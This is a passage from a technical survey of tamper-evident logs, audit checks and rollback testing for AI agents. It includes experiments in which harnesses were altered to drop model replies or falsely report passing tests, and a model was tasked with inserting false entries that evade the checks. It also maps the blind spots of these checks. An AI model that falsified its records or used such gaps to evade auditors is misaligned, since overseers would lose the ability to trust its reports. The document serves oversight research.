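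REBOUND also depends on other people to write the rules it enforces. The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, and its reviewers listed this as their one noteworthy concern. An administrator with the right permissions, or an intruder using that administrator's account, can roll back whatever the rules allow. The log records the request, so they cannot hide it, but the monitor treats it as authorised. If the firm let its accounts agent request rollbacks, a second forged letter could persuade the agent to restore an account that the supplier had closed.

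## Signed agent logs as specified and built

An insurer that covers hundreds of firms can't learn a different log format for each one. Several engineers have therefore proposed common formats for agent logs, and others have built recorders that produce such logs. Most of these designs use the hash chains, trees and signatures described earlier, but they differ in which parts of an entry they protect, who signs it and whether an outsider holds an anchor.

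### A sample entry

*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) specifies a log with one line per action and provides sample lines with working hashes and signatures. The first sample line records a policy decision about a coding agent's request to publish a software package. The second, shown here with shortened hashes, records that a user named Alice approved the request 12 seconds later.

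| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| step_id | 01J8Z7QXB2 | Identifies this action |
| action_id | kriya.gate.approval | Gives the kind of action |
| params | Rule npm-publish, approver alice, decision approved | Gives the details |
| success | true | Shows whether the action succeeded |
| ts_ms | 1755300012000 | Gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| actor | Agent claude-code, user alice | Names the agent and the user |
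| prev_hash | 18a2a79a… | Links to the previous line |
| public_key | 8a88e3dd… | Lets a reader check the signature |
| signature | 891dc88a… | Covers the first seven fields |

Two programs can write the same data with different spacing or in a different order, and each version would have a different hash. The signer and the verifier therefore need to agree on a single form, called a canonical encoding. Sahu's encoding removes the spaces, puts the seven signed fields in a fixed order and sorts the names inside params. The sample line stores its details in one order, but the signature covers them in another:

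```
stored: {"rule_id":"npm-publish","approver":"alice","decision":"approved"}
signed: {"approver":"alice","decision":"approved","rule_id":"npm-publish"}
```

The verifier rebuilds the signed form and checks the signature against it. Programs sometimes write the same decimal fraction differently, so Sahu recommends storing amounts as whole numbers of a small unit. The accounts agent's payment would appear as 420000 cents.

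Each line's prev_hash field contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous line exactly as stored, including its signature, so checking the chain requires no canonical encoding. If the firm loaded the log into a database and exported it with different spacing, every signature would still verify but the hashes would no longer match. Software can also add fields that the signature does not cover. The next line's hash protects these fields, so any in the last line are unprotected.

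In Sahu's tampering example, changing the actor field in line 1 from "alice" to "mallory" makes that line's signature fail and breaks the link in line 2.

### Four Internet-Drafts

Sahu's specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft expires after at most six months, and its authors can replace it at any time. Zhao explains that a "MUST" in a draft applies only to software that implements the draft and creates no legal duty.

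*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) and *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) propose alternative formats. The AI Identity Management System (AIMS), from an IETF working group, mainly concerns how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions.

| Draft | What the signature covers | Signer | Anchor | A limit stated in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail, version 01, August 2026 | Each whole record, but signing is optional | The agent, or a separate recorder with its own key | Optional outside timestamp | An agent that keeps its own records could omit or alter them |
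| AIVS, version 01, September 2026 | One hash for the whole session, but signing is optional | Whoever holds the key supplied with the log | None | A valid chain can describe invented actions |
| Agent Action Receipts (Sahu), version 00, August 2026 | Seven fields of each entry | The component that enforces policy beside the agent | Only for deployments that need to detect truncation | Actions that the signer never recorded leave no trace |
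| AIMS, version 00, September 2026 | Permissions, in tokens that may carry a signature | The server that grants permissions | Not mentioned in the rule on tamper evidence | A confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorization |

In AIVS, an entry's hash covers its number, session, action type, tool, cost, time and link, but not its inputs or outputs, which are the most important part. If the accounts firm used this format, someone could change the payment in entry 4 from 4,200 euros to 2,400, or replace the account number, and both the chain and the signature would still verify. Stone excludes the inputs and outputs so that software can redact passwords and shorten long outputs without breaking the chain. But software could redact and shorten the data before hashing it, which would protect the stored version.

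An AIVS file also contains its own verification program and public key. A dishonest firm could supply a program that always reports success, so the insurer should use the separate verifier that Stone distributes and get the firm's key from another source. Stone says AIVS proves completeness, but the explanation covers only entries inserted into or deleted from the chain, not actions that the software never logged.

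For high-risk systems, Agent Audit Trail requires the recorder to log the authorization decision before any payment or other change to an outside system, and the outcome afterwards, the same order as in LogAct. For agents with a verified identity, Sharif recommends a recorder independent of the agent, such as a gateway, arguing that it has no incentive to omit or alter records. That holds only if a company other than the agent's operator runs the gateway. An appendix to the draft handles this better by recommending that someone other than the operator keep the append-only copy.

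Truncation remains a problem in this format. A session normally ends with a record that contains the number of entries and a hash of the session, which someone can store elsewhere as an anchor. If the agent crashes, monitoring software adds the closing record afterwards, so someone who deleted the payment and everything after it could pass off the shortened log as the result of a crash. An agent that runs for a week would also produce no closing record until the end, unless the firm split its work into shorter sessions.

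AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that its seven minimum fields include the requested action and not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which has the same six authors as AIMS, applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. A companion to that draft, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), proposes a signed record that commits to the exact request before the system sends it. A second record commits to the hash of the request that the system logged as sent. If the account number changed between approval and payment, the two records would not match.

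### Three recorders and their attackers

Agent Flight Recorder, the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, assumes the same attacker as Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an intruder who takes over the machine and can then write false entries. Its designers explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

Each entry in Agent Flight Recorder has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. Recording the proposed action separately from the command that ran would help the accounts firm find out whether the model or the harness introduced a wrong account number. Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between model versions and may contain private information.

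PunkGo, the system in Zhang's paper, is designed for agents on a personal computer and treats the agent as the untrusted party. A small trusted program, which Zhang calls a kernel, checks each action an agent submits against a list of things the agent may change. It rejects actions outside the list and can hold risky actions until a person approves them. It also gives each agent a budget. In the reference version, reading uses no units, creating something uses 10, changing something uses 15, and running a command uses 25 plus one for every 256 bytes of output.

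The agent reports how much output a command produced. A command with 25,600 bytes of output should count as 125 units, but it would count as only 25 if the agent reported no output. The kernel's completeness guarantee covers only actions that pass through its permission checks.

PunkGo does not defend against someone with full administrative access, which the owner of a personal computer usually has. Its log can therefore help an owner find out what an agent did, but it is weak evidence when someone else suspects the owner. Comparing the log's Merkle roots with copies held by outsiders would strengthen that evidence, but PunkGo does not yet do this.

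Kuan's package, halo-record, addresses the distrust between a company that sells an agent and its customers. It runs inside the agent's software and can also import records from gateways and monitoring tools. A record imported from a bank's gateway could serve as evidence from a second writer, but the chain would show only that nobody had changed the record since the import.

The witness in halo-record is optional. Help Net Security points out that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, and says most current users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

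### Overheads and test results

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured Agent Flight Recorder on simulated workloads of up to 10,000 actions, repeating each test 30 times. The 48 microseconds per entry mentioned earlier include about 20 for plain logging, so the protections and the richer format added about 27. Each entry grew from 272 to 512 bytes, so 10,000 entries take up about 5 megabytes.

Every hundredth entry took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder closed a batch, built its tree and signed a transaction for the blockchain. A real deployment could submit that transaction in the background. The researchers also replayed 38 actions from five real coding tasks, and the full system added about 14 microseconds to each. None of these delays would matter for a payment that waits for a bank's server.

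The perfect final scores on the tamper tests are limited evidence. In every test, the researchers altered or forked a log after the recorder had written correct entries. They never had the recorder skip a payment or enter the wrong amount. They also ran the tests only once, on a fixed set of events, and did not compare the blockchain with a simpler witness such as a timestamping service.

In a separate experiment, well-structured entries were easier to search. The researchers planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct, while a search by field returned just the correct entry. A text search for the delegation of the action returned 13 matches, again with one correct. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their system with plain logging, so an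 established audit product might have done better than the text search.

Zhang reports that PunkGo's five rules, which cover append-only storage, completeness, integrity, permissions and budgets, held under adversarial testing. The median delay was below 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled about 400 actions a second. An agent that takes 300 actions a minute would use little more than 1 percent of that capacity. Zhang's threat model defines tampering as using the kernel's own interface to change committed events, so the results don't cover someone who edits the database directly or an agent that submits a false report of a command.

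Help Net Security's account of halo-record includes no speed measurements or detection tests. The package has about 5,300 lines of code and needs no other software to run, which makes it easier for a customer's security team to inspect.

### Article 12 and the unfinished standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article does not require cryptographic tamper evidence. According to Zhang, Article 19 requires firms to keep the logs for at least six months.

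Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers, such as toys and lifts. Sharif's draft gives the old date of 2 August 2026, even though it was published after the amendment.

Annex III does not list paying invoices, so the accounts agent would probably fall outside Article 12. If the firm used the same model to rank job applicants, Article 12 would probably apply to that system.

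The technical standards are also unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was a final draft in September 2026. According to the ISO record that Zhao cites, it had reached stage 50.20 on 28 August, when national standards bodies vote on the final text. Sahu says it describes what to log but does not define a common record format with integrity protection. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was also awaiting approval. A seller who promises that a log format meets either standard is therefore relying on a draft that could change.

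Commercial requirements may affect firms sooner than legal ones. Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires tamper-evident logs, and that insurers have begun to ask about them. He stands to benefit from that demand, but a customer or insurer can make a witness a condition of a contract.

### Erasing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Suppose the supplier is a sole trader who asks the firm to erase her old bank account number, and the firm has no legal reason to keep it. If entry 2 contains that number, removing the number changes the entry's hash and breaks the chain.

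Sharif's solution replaces the entry with a stub, which he calls a tombstone. The stub contains the original entry's hash, so a verifier can accept the broken link. But the old signature covered the deleted content and does not match the stub. Unless the firm signs the stub, anyone who can write to the file could remove the 4,200-euro payment in the same way and call it a privacy request. Keeping personal data out of the entries from the start would be safer.

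All three formats, and halo-record, try to limit how much sensitive data reaches the log. Sahu recommends storing hashes of sensitive content, Sharif requires hashes of inputs and outputs, and halo-record stores hashes with a redacted summary. But a plain hash doesn't hide a short value. A German account number in international form contains an eight-digit bank code, a ten-digit account number, and two check digits that anyone can calculate. Someone who knows the supplier's bank has at most 10 billion numbers to try. One modern graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so trying them all takes 10 seconds.

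An attacker can recover a number from such a hash by hashing each possible number until one matches. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse the hash to recover the data, which is true of the hash function, but this attack doesn't require reversing it. Sharif's stub may also keep a hash of the full original content, so an attacker could still guess a predictable entry after the firm erased it.

A salted commitment prevents this kind of guessing. The harness chooses a long random number r, the salt, and combines it with the private value m:

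c = H(r, m)

For the accounts agent, the process would be as follows:

1. The harness picks a new 256-bit salt for the account number and writes c in entry 2.
2. It stores the salt and the account number in a separate database, outside the log.
3. If the insurer needs to check the number, the firm supplies both, and the insurer recomputes c.
4. If the firm has to erase the number, it deletes both and adds a log entry that records the deletion.

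Before the deletion, the firm cannot claim that entry 2 contained a different number, because it would have to find another salt and number with the same hash. After the deletion, someone who guesses the right account number cannot confirm it without also guessing the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The chain and the anchors still verify because c has not changed.

Each logged value needs its own salt. If the firm used one salt for every entry, the same account number would always produce the same commitment, so readers could tell which entries referred to the same account. Deleting that salt for one supplier would also make every other supplier's entries impossible to check.

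After the deletion, entry 2 still contains the commitment, the time, the tool and perhaps the supplier's customer number. Together with other records, these may identify her. The bank and the insurer may have their own copies of the account number, and a 9 a.m. snapshot of the separate database contains both the number and the salt. If the firm restores that snapshot, it has to delete the number and salt again. The log lists the deletions and is stored outside the snapshot, so the firm can use it to find what to delete again.

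Erasing the salt also destroys evidence, because the firm can no longer prove which account number entry 2 contained, even if an employee remembers it. A dishonest firm could delete the salt for a disputed payment and claim that it was protecting the supplier's privacy. The insurer could ask the firm to deposit the salts and values for large payments with an auditor until the dispute period ends. The supplier could also keep her own copy of the salt and the number to prove what the entry contained.

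Agent Flight Recorder instead encrypts the contents of each entry with a separate key, so the firm can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand by handing over three keys. The software derives each entry's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Deleting one entry's key does not erase the entry, because the software can compute the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch key. But anyone with the master secret can recompute the batch key using their formula, so the firm would have to destroy that secret too or use independent random keys.

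Even then, the log keeps an unsalted hash of the contents, which someone could use to test guesses if the contents are predictable. The researchers say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the firm keeps its records and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

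## Experiments on altered agent records

*Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, includes experiments on a harness that writes a false record from the start. The tests of Agent Flight Recorder left out this case.

### What sixteen frameworks record

Before running any agents, the researchers searched the source code of sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A hash chain that a framework computes over its own record did not qualify. No framework had a qualifying record, and only three had part of one, an audit log that the framework adds to but that outsiders cannot check independently. Two of those three, cline and moatless-tools, also rewrite or delete their session records in normal operation.

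The researchers then rated each framework on a five-step scale of record integrity. Fourteen were on the lowest step, meaning they keep no lasting record or the software itself rewrites or deletes it. Aider and deepseek-harness reached the second step, an append-only record with a single writer. No framework reached the third step, which requires a second writer.

Claude Sonnet 5 audited each item in three separate passes and had to cite a file and line for every score. A model from another company, DeepSeek V4 Pro, repeated the audit and also found no framework with a full tamper-evident record. Human annotators checked only other parts of the audit, where they agreed with the model on 26 of 33 items, just under the researchers' minimum of 80 percent. The audit leaves out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code, and can't detect an outside log that an operator has added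 to an installation.

### Tasks, runs and predictions

The experiments used five of the sixteen harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. All five run coding agents. Eight of the fourteen tasks use small new programs to recreate failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that changes data when it should only show what would change. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects.

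Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent's model in 140 runs, two for each task on each harness. Another 140 runs used DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 was used for 84 runs on three of the harnesses and, later, 56 on the other two. No run could last more than seven minutes.

The researchers registered their design and predictions before the first run, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They expected readers of the records to name the software fault fairly often, to have little outside evidence for their answers, and to detect alterations at close to chance. The first prediction held, the second held in part, and the third failed because all three model readers did better than chance. The researchers registered 59 more predictions for the later experiments. Of these, 45 held as written, 11 failed, one held in part, and two depended on a prediction that had failed. They added some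 measures later, including the third model reader and the rule that two of three grading models must accept an answer.

### False records with valid seals

For the write-time test, the researchers changed the part of aider that saves the model's replies. In 14 runs, aider did not save the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never made, that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

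The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as Zhao's proof would predict. An outside log revealed the missing reply in all 14 runs of the first kind and the invented statement in all 14 of the second. It produced no false alarms on the 28 unaltered aider records from the main runs.

Some harnesses omit data from their records even when nobody tampers with them. When GPT-5.5 ran in SWE-agent, 37 of its 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of them because the model sent several calls at once, and 14 because they contained a time limit that SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. SWE-agent notified the model of the rejections but saved neither the rejected calls nor its notifications.

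Dai and colleagues found a gap or a mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader in 33 of 365 unaltered records from the three driving models, and 31 of those 33 came from SWE-agent. Most of the missing calls were requests that SWE-agent had refused, so they changed nothing, but they could still matter in a dispute. If the accounts agent had tried to pay a second unknown account and the harness had refused, the insurer would want to know about the attempt even though no money had moved.

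### How well readers detect alterations

An auditor without an outside log can only read the record and judge whether it looks right. To test such judgments, the researchers made 115 altered copies of records from the main runs. They deleted an entry from 46, changed one in 28 and added an invented one to 41. Three models read the altered and the original copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also judged the copies, and the result for each copy was the majority of three verdicts.

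| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Deletions found | Changes found | Inventions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini flagged 85 percent of the altered copies and Claude flagged 49 percent, but Gemini also flagged far more of the clean copies. Each model flagged exactly 50 more altered copies than clean ones. DeepSeek flagged 22 percent of the copies with a deleted entry and 20 percent of the clean copies, so its verdict was almost useless for finding deletions.

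*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an extreme example of the same problem. A model judged runs of a simulated support desk, seeing only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs. It could not have detected these faults, because the text it saw was identical to the text from the matching clean runs.

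False alarms matter even more when tampering is rare. Suppose an insurer checks 1,000 logs and ten have been altered. At the rates in the table, Claude would flag about five altered logs and 52 clean ones. Gemini would flag eight or nine altered logs and more than 400 clean ones, so only about one in 50 of the logs it flagged would have been altered.

To shorten long files, the researchers replaced repeated text with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten points. The alterations could also have been subtler. For example, when the researchers changed a test result from failed to passed, they left the error report beneath it, which a careful forger would have changed too. The human participants were volunteers from the researchers' university, so professional auditors might do better.

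A more direct question helped Claude detect only invented statements, not missing replies. The researchers gave Claude the aider records from the write-time test and asked whether each was a faithful account of the run. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented statement, probably because they contained no output from the tests that the agent claimed to have run. It rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records.

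The same models were much better at working out what had gone wrong with the software. They named the right fault in 91, 74 and 81 percent of runs when given the records, the test output and the code diff (the list of changes to the program), but in only 17, 14 and 3 percent when given the final code alone.

But the models could reach a right answer without independent evidence. Only 16 to 22 percent of the passages they cited came from text the harness had not written, and all of that text was test output or the code diff. The models also overstated how independent their evidence was. Gemini claimed that 96 percent of its citations rested on more than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check of who wrote each passage found that 41 percent did.

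### Comparing the record with an outside log

Dai and colleagues built a second logging system that does not depend on a reader's judgement. Every harness has to send requests to a model and act on its surroundings, so the system records both. A proxy relays all traffic between the harness and the model and keeps a copy. A separate recorder logs each program that starts, its exit code, and each file that changes. Both write to one append-only log outside the harness, with hash chains and an external timestamp.

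The comparison then works as follows:

1. A short rule for each harness's file format splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one message from the model, one set of tool arguments or one tool result.
2. The first check takes each unit in the outside log and looks for it in the harness's record. A missing unit suggests an omission.
3. The second check takes each unit in the harness's record and looks for it in the outside log. A unit with no match suggests that the harness invented or changed it.
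4. The software removes mismatches on a list of exemptions, which cover text that a harness may legitimately write without sending it to the model. The exemptions depend on where the text sits in the record and not on what it says.
5. An auditor examines the remaining mismatches.

In the accounts case, the outside log would contain the model's request to pay 4,200 euros. If the harness left out entry 4, the first check would report the omission. If the harness added a message about having phoned the supplier and attributed it to the model, the second check would find no such message in the model's traffic.

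The researchers also copy the harness's record as it grows, which exposes later edits as a seal with an outside anchor would. The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each format.

### Detection on new records

The two checks found 98 alterations in the 115 altered copies that the readers had judged. That test favoured the checks, because the researchers had written the rules using those records and could compare each altered copy with its original. An auditor has neither advantage, so in later tests the researchers used new runs and applied the checks to one record at a time.

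| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the second check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 37 false alarms on the DeepSeek runs are a fairer indication of what to expect when first checking unfamiliar records. Most had the same harmless cause. The last tool result of a run often isn't sent back to the model, so it appears in the harness's record but not in the model's traffic. The researchers had exempted this mismatch for one harness but extended the exemption to two others only after seeing the records.

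The researchers avoided this problem in the GPT-5.5 tests by entering the rules and exemptions in a public record before the first run. The checks raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 percent, but it is unlikely to be near the 32 percent of the earlier test. The rules were strict enough to raise alarms, since the second check flagged all 199 clean records that they compared with the outside log of a different task.

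The zeros apply only to the check for invented or changed text. The first check reported missing units in 15 of the 84 clean records, all from SWE-agent. The researchers count these as real omissions because the missing units were the rejected tool calls, but an auditor would still have to investigate 15 runs whose records nobody had tampered with. The first check also flagged 6 of 28 clean records from cline, because cline had shortened some long files when it saved them.

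The last row of the table depends on a correction. Opencode stores its record in a database, and the comparison program that the researchers had registered could not read the exported text properly, so it found only 3 of 8 deletions. After the researchers decoded the text, the same check found all 8.

The researchers also tested the checks against a model that had access to the rules. In two rounds of 50 attempts, the model tried to add a false entry that the checks would miss. The original checks caught 65 of the 100 attempts. After the first round, the researchers repaired one rule, and the repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline records, while the original flagged none.

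### When the operator or the harness lies

The comparison assumes that the harness cannot write to the outside log or reach the model by another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this with separate database permissions and a network whose only exit was the proxy. No run made an outside connection.

Tampering by the operator is harder to rule out, because the operator also runs the outside log and could pass both checks by changing the two records consistently. However, the model provider may keep its own copy of each call. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs on the first three harnesses, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the outside log byte for byte.

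The provider's copies would give the insurer evidence the firm could not rewrite, but the firm or the provider would have to agree to release them. The copies may also be incomplete. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which also matched.

A log of the model's traffic has another weakness. If the harness gives the model false information, the outside log records it unchanged. In one experiment, mini-SWE-agent was changed so that whenever a particular test failed, both the model and the record received a report that it had passed. The test failed and was misreported in 11 of 14 runs. The separate recorder had noted the failure code returned by the program that ran the test, and comparing that code with the report exposed the false report in all 11 runs. The comparison raised no alarm in 14 runs without false reports.

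In two runs where the agent had not fixed the fault, Claude correctly said so when given only the harness's record. When it also received the outside log, which repeated the false test report, it wrongly changed its answer to "fixed" both times. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they show why the researchers compared the logs mechanically.

### Costs and blind spots

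An outside log that holds one copy of the harness's record and the information needed for the checks takes 1.08 times the space of the record. The log in the experiment took 2.78 times the space because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the second writer stored each rewrite. The proxy delayed a model call by about a millisecond. The outside log also holds every message in full, so the accounts firm would have a second copy of its suppliers' bank details to protect.

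The comparison is weak for the final tool result. If the harness changes that result, the model's traffic contains nothing to compare it with, and the recorder has only the program's exit code. In the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the checks missed only one changed entry, a final test result altered from failed to passed. An exit code can reveal that kind of change, but it would not help if the accounts agent's last step were a payment and the harness changed the amount in the bank's confirmation, because the program would have returned a success code either way.

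The second check also skips the prompts that the harness writes, because nobody else witnesses them. A harness could therefore add a made-up instruction from a manager to its record without causing a mismatch in that check.

All the runs were short programming tasks on one operator's machines. An agent that works for a week would produce far more text, and some harnesses shorten old text as they run, which might cause more false alarms. None of the tasks involved payments or emails. For a payment, the recorder could confirm that the payment program ran, but not that the money moved, which only the bank could confirm.

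### DEMM-Bench and missing approvals

An accurate record may still lack the information needed to settle a dispute. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests for this with 64 synthetic cases, none of which came from a running agent. The cases cover eight kinds of record, such as signed permissions and logs of blocked tool calls. Each kind appears once in complete form and seven times with a defect, such as a removed approval or conflicting entries about who acted. Fixed rules generate the correct answers.

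The benchmark tests whether a record contains enough evidence to answer a question about one decision, such as who authorised it. Solozobov first tried simple checks that only detect whether a certain type of record is present.

| Check | Cases called sufficient | Wrongly called sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace of the agent's steps? | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| Is there a record in a valid format? | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
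| Is there a signed or hash-chained entry? | 40 of 64 | 32 (50%) |

The third check is like an insurer accepting entry 4 because its signature is valid. The check was wrong in all eight cases with a missing approval and all eight with a missing applicable policy.

The percentages are a poor guide to real logs because Solozobov chose how many records to damage. Only eight of the 64 records were sufficient, so a check that always answered "sufficient" would have been wrong 87.5 percent of the time. Two stricter checks never accepted an insufficient record. One required a full set of documents, and the other applied the validation rules for each kind of record.

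Solozobov's own method checks each piece of required information separately, and it also never classified an insufficient record as sufficient. But it was less reliable at identifying what was wrong with a record. It classified only 56 percent of the pieces correctly overall, and only 25 percent when the piece was the exact action the agent had requested or carried out.

The records in *Hearsay* are more realistic than Solozobov's because they came from working harnesses, but Dai and colleagues did not test whether they showed who had approved an action. Their comparison would accept an accurate record of a payment that nobody approved. Solozobov's cases include missing approvals but no complete, consistent record of a fabricated approval.

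## How rollback is tested

A rollback can finish without an error message and still leave a forged account number in the database, erase a clerk's correction or cause a second payment. To find such faults in advance, a tester can let the agent act on a copy of the firm's systems, roll the actions back and examine what remains. A proper test of rollback integrity needs six kinds of check, covering the restored state, everything around it and the log. Researchers have covered some of these much better than others.

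### Comparing the state before and after

The most direct check compares digests:

1. The tester declares a scope, such as the configuration folder and the supplier table, and computes a digest of everything in it.
2. The agent acts, and the tester computes the digest again to confirm that something changed.
3. The system rolls back, and the tester checks that the digest has returned to its original value.

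Without step 2, a rollback that does nothing would pass whenever the agent's action had failed. The tester also needs a separate digest of the data outside the scope, such as the other suppliers' rows, to confirm that the rollback didn't change it.

The tester has to decide which details must match after a rollback. A restored file may have a new modification time, and a restored row may be version 19 even though its contents match version 17. Requiring these details to match would cause false alarms, but ignoring file permissions could mean missing that every employee can now read a restored payroll file.

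*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores a coding agent's files and the memory of its running program together. Restoring only one would leave the program either remembering file contents that no longer exist on the disk or working with files that have changed since its memory was saved.

DeltaBox keeps files in layers. For each snapshot, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top for later edits. A rollback switches to the earlier set of layers, however far back it is. To snapshot memory, the program makes a frozen copy of itself, and the two share memory until one changes something. A restore starts a new program from the frozen copy, or from a slower disk image if the system has discarded that copy to save space. The restored program receives its next command only after both its files and memory are restored.

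DeltaBox took 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore from a frozen copy and 9.29 from a disk image. E2B and CubeSandbox, which restore a whole virtual machine, took about 425 and 644 milliseconds on the same kind of work. Each DeltaBox snapshot took about 11 milliseconds, while the agent was already waiting for the model.

There is weaker evidence that DeltaBox restores the right state. Dong and colleagues ran 61 checks on the file layers, all of which passed, including cases where a file was open or deleted at the moment of the switch. In a separate speed test, they started up to 64 programs from one frozen copy, and each program read back and verified 64 mebibytes of inherited memory. The main workload was searching for fixes to real software bugs, with an average of 27.8 restores per search. Dong and colleagues report how long these restores took, but not how often the restored files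 and memory matched the originals.

DeltaBox does not cover the operating system's kernel, the program that handles network traffic, files outside the task's folder or anything on other machines. It could restore the accounts agent's configuration file in entry 1 if that file was in the task's folder, but not a supplier database on another server.

Testers can easily overlook caches in other programs. Suppose the firm's payment program loaded the forged account number at 14:05 and kept it in memory. The firm restores the database at 14:20 and the digests match, but the program still pays the forger at 14:30. A tester therefore has to list the programs that read the restored data and check which value each one now holds.

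### Trying an inverse on many starting states

A system that saves no snapshot may reverse an action by running the inverse action. One successful trial is weak evidence that this works, because the inverse may work only from some starting states. Suppose the agent adds a supplier to the approved list, and the inverse removes that supplier. This restores the original list unless the supplier was already on it, in which case adding it changed nothing and the inverse removes a supplier that the firm had properly approved.

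Programmers find such errors by generating hundreds of starting states at random, running the action and its inverse on each, and comparing digests. For the bank details in entry 2, the starting states should include a supplier with no account, one with two accounts, and one whose account number already matches the new one.

Nobody seems to have published a test like this for an agent's tools. Kang and colleagues evaluated their system for finding inverses without simulating the complete state after each action, and they scored the customer-service task instead of the inverse.

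In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that actions can be reversed exactly. Their agents repair failures in cloud services. Whenever an agent changes a resource, STRATUS adds the command and the resource's recorded state to a stack. To undo a failed repair, it works back from the top of the stack, restoring each resource. It refuses actions that can't be undone or converts them into ones that can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

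A rule that the paper calls transactional non-regression decides when to undo. STRATUS treats up to 20 commands as one transaction and computes a severity score before and after it:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. STRATUS keeps the changes if the score has not risen and reverses all of them otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a failure starts with a score of 15. The agent stops the service and installs a faulty version, which raises the score to 24 and then 30. STRATUS undoes both steps, and the score returns to 15.

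Chen and colleagues prove that no transaction leaves the system with a higher score than it had when the failure was detected. The proof assumes that an undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is difficult in practice for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems. A score of 15 after an undo doesn't show that the state was restored exactly, because the wrong version of a program could be running with the same number of alerts. The guarantee also applies only between transactions, so customers may experience the system at a score of 30 while the agent is working.

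A mathematical proof, such as Eisenach and colleagues' proof for recorded file edits, can replace trials for simple operations, but an inverse that depends on a database's rules or a bank's software still needs trials.

### Crashing the system at every step

A harness that records the action it is about to take, takes it and then records the outcome can crash after any of these three steps. The accounts agent's five actions therefore have 15 crash points. Undoing or compensating for all five adds another 15, since a refund request can fail halfway just as a payment can.

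At each test point, the tester stops the program, restarts it, lets the recovery finish and counts the actions that took place. The count has to come from outside the program, because a rollback may have removed the program's own record of an action, such as a payment.

*Resume Means Resume* applies this method to five agent frameworks. In one test, the operating system kills the program at a chosen point without letting it clean up, and a ledger on disk counts the effects. This is a harsher test than an ordinary program error, which may still let the program save its state before it stops. No language model takes part, so any difference between runs comes from the framework. One framework, LangGraph, did not repeat completed work after a planned pause but did repeat it after a kill.

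The paper also describes correct behaviour in a small formal model. A program checked every state the model could reach, 7.4 million in the largest version. The researcher, Sajjad Khan, then introduced six kinds of fault one at a time to see which guarantees each broke. Checking a model covers combinations that nobody would think to test, but the result applies only to the model, not to the frameworks' code.

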